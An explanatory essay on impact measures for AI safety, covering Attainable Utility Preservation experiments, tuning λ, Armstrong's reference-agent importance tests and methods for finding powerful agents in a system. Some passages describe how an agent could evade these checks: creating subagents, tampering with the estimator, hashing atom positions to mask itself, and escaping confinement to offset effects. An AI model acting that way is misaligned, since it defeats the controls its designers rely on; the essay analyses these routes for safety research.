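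Five random rewards were enough for good results in the experiments. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a forum post about them, reports that performance with fewer rewards dropped most in Options, which had the most states. Its author worried that serious environments might need exponentially more rewards. But the post also describes the penalty as an estimate, from a random sample of rewards, of the average change over all of them. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how much the change varies between rewards, not directly on the number of states. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, the typical error is 45% with 5 rewards and 18% with 30. A few rewards are enough when an action affects most goals to a similar degree, as it would if it removed something useful for most of them.

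### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much harder test. Its levels are large grids of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's neighbours determine whether it stays alive, dies or comes to life. A level has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can grow into chaos. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns that are already there. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to this score.

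A table of values is impossible at this size, and a reward that assigned a random number to each state would take far too much experience to learn. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) trained neural networks in three stages instead:

- For 100,000 steps the agent acted at random, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, learned to describe each scene with a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
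- For the next million steps a second network learned the Q-values for this reward.
- For the last 3.9 million steps the agent trained on the task reward minus the penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty here has no scale, so this λ isn't comparable with the 0.67 of the gridworlds. There were also no rollouts.

The researchers compared this agent with one trained by the same method, proximal policy optimization, without a penalty. For each task they generated four sets of eight levels and trained several agents on each set. They had tuned the settings only on the first task in the table.

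| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

A simpler agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from the start of the level, had fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. These levels are static, so the agent causes almost every change. In the last task, where cells appear by themselves, the simpler agent usually wandered and earned no reward. AUP's advantage over counting changed cells is therefore clearest in a world that also changes by itself.

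Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes increased the task reward. The paper suggests that the penalty may have guided learning by steering the agent away from pointless disruption. The extra networks raised the computing time per run from about 6 to 8 hours on a graphics processor.

The paper also varied the settings on the easy levels. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Sampling error would have shrunk with more rewards, so the problem probably lay elsewhere, perhaps in the learned values. Scene descriptions with more than one number also tended to give worse side-effect scores. In that case, the paper found that the auxiliary rewards were harder to learn.

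It is also unclear how much of the success came from attainable utility. One reader suggested penalising the change in the autoencoder's description of the next scene, without using any values. If this worked equally well, most of the success would be due to the compressed description. The paper's closest comparison replaced the autoencoder with a random formula applied to a coarse image of the scene. That agent cut side effects by 48% in the last task but did little to reduce them in the others, so the choice of description clearly matters.

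### What has been scaled up since

The theory has advanced further than the experiments. SafeLife is still the most complex test of AUP in Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and Turner acknowledges that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. The SafeLife paper had postponed tests on the suite's navigation tasks and harder levels, and in worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

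*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the definition to partly observed worlds by averaging each auxiliary utility over the states the agent considers possible. It proposes computing the penalty from a language model's internal representations, but lists scaling this to agents that use tools for hours as an open problem.

The penalty may also miss distant effects. A 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation* predicts that the method will solve much of the side-effect problem for a robot of less than human ability that handles nearby objects. But if the agent acts on something across the world, its own auxiliary values may hardly change.

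In a later note on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner also warns against reading a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. He compares reward to a learning rate for each piece of data, which strengthens or weakens whatever produced the behaviour. An agent trained on a penalised reward may have learned habits that kept the penalty low in training, without any aim of having little impact, and those habits might not carry over to new situations. The convergence proof doesn't remove this worry, because it covers complete tables and not neural networks.

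### Choosing λ

The corridor shows what is at stake in the choice of λ. Suppose that the locking door (action a) pays a task reward of 1, the archway (action b) pays 0.8, and doing nothing pays 0. The scaled penalties are 0.556, 0.106 and 0. An agent that considers only the present step then compares

$$1-0.556\lambda,\qquad 0.8-0.106\lambda,\qquad 0$$

The agent picks the locking door when λ is below 0.444, picks the archway when λ is between 0.444 and about 7.58, and does nothing when λ is higher. If the locking door is the harmful action, any λ in the middle range works, and the top of that range is about 17 times the bottom.

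Estimation errors narrow the range. With errors of 0.05 in the Q-values, an unlucky combination shrinks it to between 0.64 and 3.3.

Unpredictable side effects can eliminate the range of λ in which the archway is best. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment every action, however ordinary, leads to a very different future from inaction. If this difference adds 1 to the scaled penalty of both actions, the archway is best only for λ between 0.444 and 0.72. If it adds 2, the archway is never best, and the agent takes the locking door up to a λ of 0.39 and does nothing above that. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the irrelevant changes. A coarser description of the world helps only if the coarse features aren't chaotic too, as the weather would be.

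Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues consider the usual ways of tuning insufficient. In the corridor, a designer who lowers λ from 8 to 0.2 in one step goes from an idle robot to one that locks the door. The SafeLife training instead raised λ from near zero, because an agent starting with a high λ would have learned to stand still. Starting with a low λ is harmless in a simulation, but a physical robot would begin its training with hardly any restraint.

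*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single λ with fixed priorities. The agent has five separate goals, listed here from highest weight to lowest: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. The weights must differ by enough that no gain in task reward can outweigh a breach of a higher goal. For example, if task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty that matters is 0.1, low impact needs more than 20 times the weight of the task. A λ of 20 would stop the corridor robot from using even the archway.

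The paper proves that the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned goals and in planning. For a single decision, the bound multiplies the error in the learned goals by 4 and by a factor that depends on the margins between the weights. Over 20 steps with γ = 0.9, the multiplier of 4 rises to about 2,600, so the guarantee requires very accurate estimates. Setting the margins automatically remains an open problem.

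*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight during use, according to the losses observed so far.

### Raising the allowance step by step

Turner has worked out when a designer can search for λ safely. With r = 1/λ, the agent picks the plan with the highest utility − impact/r. When r is tiny, the agent does nothing, and as r grows, plans with more impact become worthwhile. The designer wants an acceptable plan to become the best well before any catastrophic one does.

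If utilities lie between 0 and 1, four numbers are enough to guarantee this:

- the most impact that an acceptable plan could have, say 1
- the least impact that a catastrophe could have, say 10
- the utility of the best acceptable plan, say 0.7
- the utility of the worst acceptable plan, say 0.4

Once r reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the best acceptable plan scores at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Every harmless plan that isn't good enough has a utility below 0.4, so it scores less. A catastrophe scores at most 1 − 10/r, which stays below zero until r reaches 10, and doing nothing never scores less than zero. Between 3.3 and 10, the agent therefore picks an acceptable plan. In general, the top of the safe range is at least

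$$\frac{\text{least catastrophic impact}}{\text{most acceptable impact}}\times(\text{best acceptable utility}-\text{worst acceptable utility})$$

times the bottom, which is 3 in this example. A designer who starts low and doubles r each time can't jump over the range.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the corridor it guarantees a factor of 4.2, but the true factor is 17. The true factor is larger because the agent switches to the locking door only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty for the extra impact. Switching adds 0.2 in reward and 0.45 in penalty, which is much less reward per unit of penalty than the archway offers.

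The designer also needs a safe starting budget, since the guarantee covers only ratios. Turner suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* reports experimental support for raising the budget in steps, but the experiments were in gridworlds, where mistakes do no real harm.

The result is useful because the designer can estimate the four numbers without listing every possible plan. The hard one to estimate is the least impact of a catastrophe. To claim that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of an acceptable plan, the designer must already trust that the measure gives catastrophes high impact. The theorem gives a safe way to set λ for a good measure, but it doesn't correct a measure that gives some catastrophes low impact.

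### Can a measure be value-neutral, safe and useful?

Soon after Turner proposed AUP, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an impact measure can't have all three of these properties: it doesn't depend on human values, it prevents every catastrophic plan, and it still lets the AI do useful things. Any two are easy to get. For example, a penalty that exceeds the budget for every action except the no-op has the first two, but an AI with that penalty never does anything. Shah noted that this penalty met all but one of the requirements Turner had listed at the time.

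Shah thought that AUP either couldn't allow a useful task, such as designing a robot to care for the elderly, or would also allow some catastrophic plan for another goal. Designing the robot might, for instance, teach people enough to build a dangerous AI. Shah worried that useful and catastrophic plans can have equally large effects and differ only in whether people want them. Shah didn't claim to have a proof, but wanted anyone who proposes a measure to explain why the argument fails for it.

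Turner replied that it was far too early to call the problem impossible. One person had developed AUP with two months' work, and it had already removed several difficulties that had looked just as hopeless. Turner also distinguished ruling out a goal from ruling out some ways of reaching it, and said nobody had yet found a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue with low impact.

Another reply was that AUP takes some account of human values without anyone writing them down. If people dislike what the agent is doing, they are more likely to switch it off, which changes its attainable utilities and raises the penalty. Shah welcomed this but objected that an agent that relies on people's approval to tell good plans from bad ones is no longer neutral about values. Shah also objected that approval can't make up for every restriction, since an agent might still refuse to stop an asteroid that people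 wanted it to stop.

Krakovna gave up the first property, neutrality, instead. She suspected that no useful measure can be entirely neutral, because in the real world irrelevant physical details would dominate the penalty. But she didn't think neutrality mattered much, since an impact measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a full account of human values. One way to get information about what people value is to look at how they have left the world. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, people have probably taken care to avoid it, and an agent can infer this without asking anyone. Another way is to choose auxiliary rewards that cover a broad sample of what people care about.

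This seems the best answer to Shah so far. The chaotic corridor shows how irrelevant effects can leave no λ that is both safe and useful, and some information about which effects matter would make such a λ possible again. Even in SafeLife, such information entered indirectly. The researchers chose the auxiliary reward without regard to green cells, but they tuned the settings on a task where they could see the side-effect score, which counts only green cells.

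Krakovna had proposed testing impact measures on games as complex as Atari's to find out whether they leave an agent able to do anything. SafeLife is about that complex, and the AUP agent still earned its reward there, which is real evidence against the idea that AUP would paralyse an agent. We can learn little about catastrophes from this result, since the worst an agent can do in SafeLife is ruin some patterns of cells.

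## Comparing an agent's importance with that of other agents

To set a budget for impact, a designer has to know how much impact counts as large. An impact of 50 means 50 units of some reward, but rewards have no natural unit. The scales in earlier sections divide impact by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, or by the impact of making one paperclip. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed comparing the agent with other agents instead. He reasoned that although agents are hard to define, anyone able to build a dangerous AI can also produce examples of agents to use as reference points.

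### Importance as a difference in expectations

Let S be the agent whose influence the designers want to limit, and X the event that switches it on. Let v be a utility function, which gives every possible future a number. The importance of X for v is

$$I_v(X)=\left|\,\mathbb{E}(v\mid X)-\mathbb{E}(v\mid \neg X)\,\right|$$

where ¬X means that X does not happen. If v counts paperclips, and one expects 102 of them with the agent on and 100 with it off, X has an importance of 2. Help and harm count equally.

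Armstrong would have preferred a measure that works without choosing a utility function. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong's 2012 post, begins with a game of chess against Deep Blue. A human player can't predict the machine's moves but knows how the game will end, so the most useful fact about the game is the machine's goal. If an AI has little impact, by contrast, whether somebody built it should matter less than the rest of our information about the world.

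The post tries to measure how much each fact contributes to a forecast. Evidence is very repetitive, so one would first compress it, but every bit then seems equally informative. The name of the next US president matters no more than the name of a plant in Armstrong's back garden, because the plant also eventually moves particles all over the planet. Armstrong admitted having no clear way to measure importance, and in 2015 still thought it moderately unlikely that a universal measure exists. The formula above replaces this approach.

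### The reference agents

Armstrong uses three kinds of reference agent. An *unrestricted maximiser*, M, pursues v with no limit on its impact. Designers who can specify S can probably specify M by leaving out the restrictions. A *weak maximiser* also pursues v and makes some progress, but people can easily thwart it. The third is a human being, whose importance is the difference their death would make.

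The comparison only requires an estimate of what would happen if someone built M, so nobody has to build it. The designers can keep the probability that M is built close to zero, or at exactly zero if they have a causal model.

M also brings attainable utility into the measure. Switching M on raises v from the value it would have had anyway to roughly the most an agent like M could attain. Dividing S's importance by M's therefore gives the change S makes as a share of the possible change.

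Armstrong chose a maximiser because it would notice its competitors. It would spread rapidly through everything within its reach, building tracking devices and factories. If another agent were in its path, the maximiser would either detect it, find its own plans hampered, or face an agent so well hidden that it had no visible effect on those plans. Armstrong concludes that any agent the maximiser finds unimportant is almost certainly unimportant.

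This argument is convincing for influence over resources, but much less so for influence over people. If a chatbot made half a country miserable, that would do little to help a paperclip maximiser make paperclips. If factories already covered the world, the chatbot would have no people left to influence.

### Two tests

Let Y be the event that switches on M, and e the evidence available before either agent exists. Armstrong assumes that X and Y are so far apart that not even light could get from one to the other, so neither event can affect whether the other happens. The agent S should then meet two conditions:

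$$I(Y\mid X,e)\;\gg\;I(X\mid Y,e)$$

$$\left|\,I(X\mid Y,e)-I(X\mid \neg Y,e)\,\right|\approx 0$$

The first condition is that S matters far less than M in a world with both agents. The second is that S matters about as much whether or not M is in the world.

The second condition is easy to underrate. The table gives the expected value of v in four possible worlds for two agents in the role of S.

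| Tested agent | Neither agent on | Only S on | Only M on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 100 | 102 | 900 | 902 |
| Destructive | 100 | 0 | 900 | 899 |

The modest agent has an importance of 2 with or without M, and M has an importance of 800, so the modest agent passes both tests. The destructive agent would ruin everything if left alone, but M would stop it with a loss of 1. In a world with M, the destructive agent therefore has an importance of 1 and M has an importance of 899, so the destructive agent passes the first test more easily than the modest agent does. It fails the second test because its importance without M is 100. This second figure is the one that matters to the designers, because the actual world will almost certainly not contain M.

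Armstrong concedes that "≫" has no exact meaning. A designer could require a factor of ten, but the proposal gives no reason to prefer ten to a thousand. M is also a lenient standard, since an agent a tenth as important as something that takes over the planet could still be a disaster. That leniency is a good reason to repeat both tests with the weak maximiser.

### More than one utility

A result for a single utility can be misleading, because the agents may rank differently under another. Suppose switching on S changes the expectation of one utility by 2, while the weak maximiser changes it by 30 and the unrestricted maximiser by 800. For a second utility, S changes the expectation by 50 and the weak maximiser by 20.

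| | Tested agent | Weak maximiser | Tested agent ÷ weak maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility | 2 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Second utility | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Maximum over both | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

On the first utility, S has a fifteenth of the weak maximiser's importance and a four-hundredth of the unrestricted maximiser's, so it passes if the required factor is ten. Armstrong wants the result to hold for every utility in a broad class, and suggests taking the maximum, or a smoothed maximum, over the class. With the maximum over both utilities, S scores 50 and the weak maximiser 30, so S fails. It would still pass against the unrestricted maximiser, which scores at least 800.

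But the maxima depend on the units. If the designer divides the second utility by 100, S scores 0.5 on it and the weak maximiser 0.2. The maxima become 2 and 30, and S passes although nothing in the world has changed. The ratio for the second utility stays at 2.5, so it is safer to calculate the ratio for each utility and then take the largest. Unlike the scaled AUP penalty, the ratio also stays the same if the designer adds a constant to a utility.

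The maximum is also stricter than Armstrong's first idea. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a March 2015 post, proposes that an agent's existence should make little difference to the expected value of v for many different v. It suggests combining the utilities with a soft minimum, because a few extreme cases could dominate an average. In the example, the minimum is 2 for S and 20 for the weak maximiser, so S would pass with a factor of ten. The maximum seems better for a safety test, because an agent then fails if it matters a great deal for even one utility.

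Unlike the two tests, the same post requires that a maximiser of v gain little by changing S's goal to v. If S is the AI from the earlier example that piles up steel behind a fence, X has no importance for shipbuilding, but a shipbuilder would gain a great deal by redirecting S.

However, an agent can fail a strict test just for doing its job. Suppose v is 1 if an email account is free of spam and 0 otherwise. A working spam filter raises v from 0 to 1, and not even the most powerful maximiser could raise it further. The ratio is therefore 1, and the filter fails. To avoid this, the class of utilities has to leave out goals this close to the agent's task, or include only goals that a powerful maximiser could advance much further than the agent does.

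### Who makes the estimate

Somebody has to work out these expectations. Armstrong imagines an abstract predictor with immense computing power, which exists nowhere and so has no switching-on event of its own. Its estimate of the importance of X, in a world where a maximiser of some utility v′ has been switched on, is

$$I^{*}_{v}(X\mid Y_{v'},e)=\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{*}(v\mid X,Y_{v'},e)-\mathbb{E}^{*}(v\mid \neg X,Y_{v'},e)\,\right|$$

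The asterisk here marks the idealised predictor, not an optimal policy. We then take the maximum over v′, then over v. S must be unimportant for every utility in the class, whichever maximiser is in the world with it.

Since the predictor doesn't exist, S has to estimate what the predictor would conclude, which gives S a role in judging itself. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem for any penalty that an AI calculates with its own probabilities. If the designers define the estimator as "the output of that box over there", the AI can tamper with the box. Even a change in how the AI processes its inputs might alter the penalty.

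If nobody can define the idealised predictor, Armstrong would use a maximiser in a sealed box. From inside it, the maximiser can stop S from being created by giving up a fixed amount of v. Suppose it stops S when the amount is 40 but not when it is 60. S's existence must then reduce the maximiser's v by between 40 and 60 units, and the designers can infer this from its actions without relying on its reports. If S would *help* the maximiser, it won't give up any v to stop S, so the designers would have to offer it v for doing so. A second boxed agent, built to the same design as S, could be able to overrule the maximiser by giving up some of its own utility, which would give the second agent a reason to model the maximiser accurately. Weak maximisers are probably too limited for this work.

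### The eleven assumptions

Armstrong lists the assumptions this method makes about what is possible. Some of them only strengthen the comparison, and the designers can do without them.

| | Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We can define S, M and the events that switch them on | No fallback |
| 2 | We can define a weak maximiser and its switching-on event | Compare with M only |
| 3 | We can define the idealised predictor | Use a boxed maximiser |
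| 4 | We can define the same concepts inside the agents | No fallback |
| 5 | The agents can estimate one another's behaviour | No fallback |
| 6 | We can define a broad class of utilities that don't care about S or X for their own sake | No fallback |
| 7 | A universal measure of importance exists | Use differences in expected utility |
| 8 | Y can stand for the existence of a maximiser in general | Use one specific maximiser |
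| 9 | The same holds for a weak maximiser | Use one specific weak maximiser |
| 10 | We can define an event that amounts to a particular person's death | Leave people out of the comparison |
| 11 | We can define the death, or the birth and growing up, of a person in general | Use particular people |

**Definable agents and events (1 to 4, and 10).** The first assumption is mostly an engineering problem, since the designers write S and can send its start signal through a wire. The fourth is harder because S has to identify the wire, the signal and the other agents within its own description of the world, and the designers have to check that it has identified the right things. Assumption 10 is also difficult because a death is evidence about other events. If a head of state dies, it is more likely that a war or coup is under way, and a comparison by conditional probability would count the effects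 of the war or coup as part of that person's importance.

**Agents that predict one another (5).** If M and S predict each other, each forecast depends on the other. Suppose each picks a side of a coin, and M wins if the sides match while S wins if they differ. If M predicts with certainty that S will pick heads, and S knows this, S picks tails, so the prediction is wrong. Armstrong hoped that Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein's theory of self-referential probabilities would solve the problem.

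Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) later solved a general version of this problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies from the class the others are using. Each player can therefore hold consistent beliefs that don't rule out what the others do.

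The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. The device avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. For example, if S asks whether S is more likely than not to pick heads and then does the opposite of the answer, the device answers yes half the time. S then picks heads half the time, so neither answer is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own future behaviour.

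The solution is only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can ever tell how close the latest guess is. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because an importance estimated at 2 today may turn out to be 50. Wyeth and colleagues also prove that their players' behaviour approaches an equilibrium, but the players get there by learning from a long history of play, which an agent that is never switched on doesn't have. So assumption 5 holds in theory, but not yet in a form that a designer could use.

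**Utilities without a stake in the agent (6).** Suppose v rewards building staples if X happens and paperclips if it doesn't. X is then extremely important for v even if S does nothing, so v has to be excluded. But the utilities that remain must still depend on what S does to the rest of the world, such as using up all the metal.

This rules out the most obvious tool, which is to make the utility v indifferent to X. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI in a building rigged with explosives, and a person with a finger on the detonator. The AI has every reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to the explosion. Full indifference to X would make the expected value of v the same with and without X, so the importance of X would be zero whatever S did. The measure needs a utility that ignores the bare fact of X but not its consequences, and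 the line between the two isn't sharp. For example, S's electricity consumption is a consequence of X, but it reveals little except that S is running. Armstrong wants the class of utilities to be too large for anything in the universe to go through one by one, and the proposal gives no rule for drawing this line at that scale.

Assumption 7, a measure of importance, is the one Armstrong doubts most. The fallback makes it unnecessary but doesn't guarantee that the number matches what people mean by importance. *Tackling the subagent problem*, which Armstrong posted in January 2016, still lists this match among the tricky parts.

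**Reference agents in general (8, 9 and 11).** If Y refers to one specific maximiser, S could affect that maximiser in particular, for example by trying to destroy it. S would then be highly important in a world with M, so showing that S is equally important without M would not be reassuring. Armstrong would therefore define Y as the existence of a maximiser somewhere, in any form, with some starting resources. If S destroyed every such maximiser, the existence of one would make no difference. M's importance would be zero, and S would have to be less important than that to pass.

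To define a maximiser in general, Armstrong asks whether "this object is a v maximiser" is a good model of the object. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later gave a numerical answer to almost the same question. Its method takes the Boltzmann policies for v at every level of competence and finds the one that best predicts the object's behaviour. The score is that policy's predictive accuracy minus the accuracy of a random guess. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always does, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

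The score doesn't depend on the units of v, because doubling v and halving β gives the same policy. With a fixed β, doubling the cheese's utility would make the mouse that always finds the cheese look more goal-directed. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, but MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can give such cases a minus sign.

The score measures how well a goal explains the choices, not how much those choices can achieve. A mouse that chooses perfectly gets the top score for its decision, even though it is no threat to anybody. So the score can help define a maximiser, but it can't distinguish a weak one from a strong one. Armstrong's list of starting resources would have to do that, and Armstrong thinks such a list is considerably easier to write than an abstract definition of "resources".

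Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if stepping left started to move a mouse to the right, a goal-directed mouse would learn to step the other way, but a clockwork mouse would not. Kenton and colleagues derive a procedure that finds agents in data. MacDermott and colleagues object that someone must first label some variables by hand, and that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an agent.

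*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that any of this can be objective, arguing that a score of this kind shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This isn't a problem for Armstrong's definition, which requires only a good model. But the designers then have to choose the models and decide how close a fit is enough, and S may be able to exploit those choices.

The deaths of an average person and a president differ enormously in importance, so "no more important than a human" could be a strict limit or a very loose one, depending on whose death is used. A definition that covers people in general, as in Assumption 11, would avoid this choice, but Armstrong presents it as an ideal without saying how to reach it.

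### The importance of knowing X

Armstrong and Levinstein have a closely related proposal in their paper, under the name "the importance of knowing X". If an AI has a high impact, learning whether it is on should reveal much more about the future than an ordinary fact would. For a low-impact AI, X should not stand out from a long list of other facts. Their penalty is

$$R=\max_{u'\in\,\mathcal{U},\;\mathcal{S}\subset\mathcal{F}}\left|\,\mathbb{E}(u'\mid \mathcal{S}\cup X)-\mathbb{E}(u'\mid \mathcal{S}\cup \neg X)\,\right|$$

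Here 𝒰 is a large set of utility functions, and 𝒮 is any selection from a large set ℱ of facts about the world. One suggestion is to have the AI, or some other very capable system, choose a class of utilities likely to include whatever people do or might care about. The designers would then add other utilities in case this class has unforeseen weaknesses. Such a set would help in the case of the miserable country, since some of its utilities depend on how people feel.

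Taking the maximum over sets of facts detects effects that cancel on average. Suppose S takes a gamble that raises a utility by 10 if a coin lands heads and lowers it by 10 if it lands tails. Without knowledge of the coin, the expected change is zero and X looks unimportant. Given the fact that the coin landed heads, X's importance is 10. Armstrong's formula uses a single body of evidence from before S exists, so it would miss the gamble's effect.

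The facts can also be too detailed. If ℱ includes the exact vote totals and the voter's habits, then for some selection of facts, the choice between apricots and biscuits for breakfast decides a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want that breakfast to count as high impact. ℱ therefore has to contain the coin and leave out the breakfast, and choosing the set again requires judging how finely to describe the world.

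Naiff and Goel restate the penalty for single actions by replacing X with the agent's action and ¬X with the no-op. The motivating idea is to compare X with other facts, but in both versions R is just a number in units of u′, with nothing to compare it to. Armstrong's reference agents provide a comparison. "Somebody has switched on a maximiser" is also a fact about the world, and its importance is an example of a very large R.

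Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a measure with a natural scale, based on how easily X can be detected later. If no evidence can now settle whether someone lived in nineteenth-century London, that person presumably had very little impact. To apply this idea, an ideal observer is given random samples of data from, say, fifty years after X. The measure is the share of the data the observer needs before the evidence favours X having happened, or not having happened, by about ten to one. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a *smaller* share means a larger impact. However, the measure captures detectability, which is different from importance. An AI that printed a small star on every banknote would be easy to detect but would hardly matter.

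### Subagents and offsetting

One advantage of importance over AUP is that it covers whatever S sets in motion. *The subagent problem is really hard*, another of Armstrong's 2015 posts, discusses whether a company, an employee, a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate, or an idea that spreads through the population would count as a subagent. Since no definition seems to cover them all, the post suggests limiting subagents' influence instead of banning them. AUP measures what the original agent can do, so an agent can escape it by building a second one. Naiff and Goel add that this works only if the first agent does not control the second once the second starts to act, because otherwise the second agent's actions count as the first's. The importance of X includes the second agent's effects whether or not the first agent controls it, because the second agent would not exist if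 S had never run.

The same comparison gives S a reason to offset its effects, as the inaction baseline does. In a comment under the 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described an AI that only answers questions. Its answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

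Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs, and that the AI believes one sneeze hardly changes the chance of a hurricane anywhere. This is a good answer only if the AI can't predict the weather. Reference agents reduce the problem if the designers use them to set a limit instead of a penalty. S then only has to stay well below the weak maximiser, so it gains nothing by cancelling effects that are already small. It still has a reason to cancel any large effect it can foresee, including a good one.

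## Ranking the parts of a system

Designers can compare an agent with reference agents only if they know which agent they are testing. If they only suspect that a powerful agent is hiding somewhere in a large system, they have to find it first. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong proposes calculating the importance of every part of the world and looking for the part with the highest value.

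### Searching for a powerful agent

The hypothetical resource-gathering agent introduced earlier judges which parts of the system are important. Almost any other agent uses up resources, so the judge has a reason to care about nearly all of them. The judge can either choose facts to pass on or choose a few bits of the world to change. In the second case, the part it most wants to change is the most important one. Armstrong also imagines letting the judge plant hypothetical bombs, which it would probably use on rivals.

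Repeating the calculation at successive moments would show how importance shifts between parts of the system. Before someone switches on a very powerful AI, importance is concentrated in the preparations. It peaks when the AI starts, or when the AI escapes if it was confined. If the AI's importance later drops suddenly, the AI has either failed or created a subagent, and a matching rise elsewhere indicates where the subagent is. The method can also show whether the first AI still controls the subagent, because changing the first AI's goal would then remain very valuable.

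An agent that knows about the search could try to make everything else look important too. In Armstrong's example, it computes a cryptographic hash of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and bases its behaviour on the result. A hash is a number that changes completely if any part of the input changes, so every atom matters a great deal. Armstrong's remedy is to recalculate with the agent absent. The atoms then lose their importance because they mattered only through the agent's response to them.

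Suppose a version has three switches, two of which are currently on. A rival counts how many are on and leaves the judge 10 units of resources if the number is even and none if it is odd. Without the rival, the judge would get 20.

| Change | Effect as things stand | Effect with the rival gone | Effect with switch 1 jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip switch 2 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Flip switch 3 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
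| Remove the rival | +10 | – | +10 |

When nothing is removed, each switch matters as much as the rival does. A searcher doesn't need to know in advance which part is the agent, because they can remove each part in turn. In this example, only removing the rival makes the switches unimportant. If a cable powered the rival, cutting it would have the same effect, but that is hardly a fault for someone who wants to stop the rival. The amount of computation is a greater difficulty, since a world of N parts needs about N² such calculations, each with a forecast of everything that follows.

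Armstrong concedes in a later post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, that the method detects influential decisions in general, and creating a subagent is only one kind. A part of a system can be important without being an agent, or an agent without being important. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. The thermostat *together with its designers* is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. By the same definition, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, however much damage it could do. Someone worried about damage should therefore search for important parts rather than for agents.

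### Two generators and a controller

In a small system, one can calculate the importance of every part by hand. Suppose a factory has a controller C and two generators, A and B. It produces 1 unit of output if C and at least one generator work, and nothing otherwise.

Removing C from the complete factory has an impact of 1. Removing either generator, A or B, has an impact of 0 because the other is still there, but removing both has an impact of 1. These figures change if another part is already missing, as in the switch example. If A is missing, removing B has an impact of 1. If C is missing, removing the generators has no impact.

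The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, takes all these cases into account. A part's Shapley value here is the fraction of possible orders in which production starts when that part is added, if the parts are added one at a time. C starts production in four of the six orders, those where at least one generator is already there. A does so only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 for each generator. Shapley values always add up to the total output, which makes them suitable for sharing out credit or costs.

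Reliability engineers have faced the same problem since the 1960s. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, review their measures, of which the best known is Birnbaum's:

$$B_i = h(\text{part } i \text{ works}) - h(\text{part } i \text{ has failed})$$

Here h is the probability that the whole system works, given how reliable the other parts are. If parts fail independently, the measure B is also the probability that the other parts are in a state where part i determines whether the system works. Suppose each part is 90% reliable. Part C determines whether the system works if at least one generator works, which has probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Generator A determines whether the system works if C works and generator B has failed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

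| Measure | C | A | B | Useful for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the complete factory | 1 | 0 | 0 | which single part the factory can do without |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | how to share the credit for the output |
| Birnbaum, each part 90% reliable | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | where a small gain in reliability helps most |
| Birnbaum, each part 50% reliable | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | which positions matter when nobody knows the reliabilities |
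| Improvement, each part 90% reliable | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.009 | which part to replace with a perfect one |

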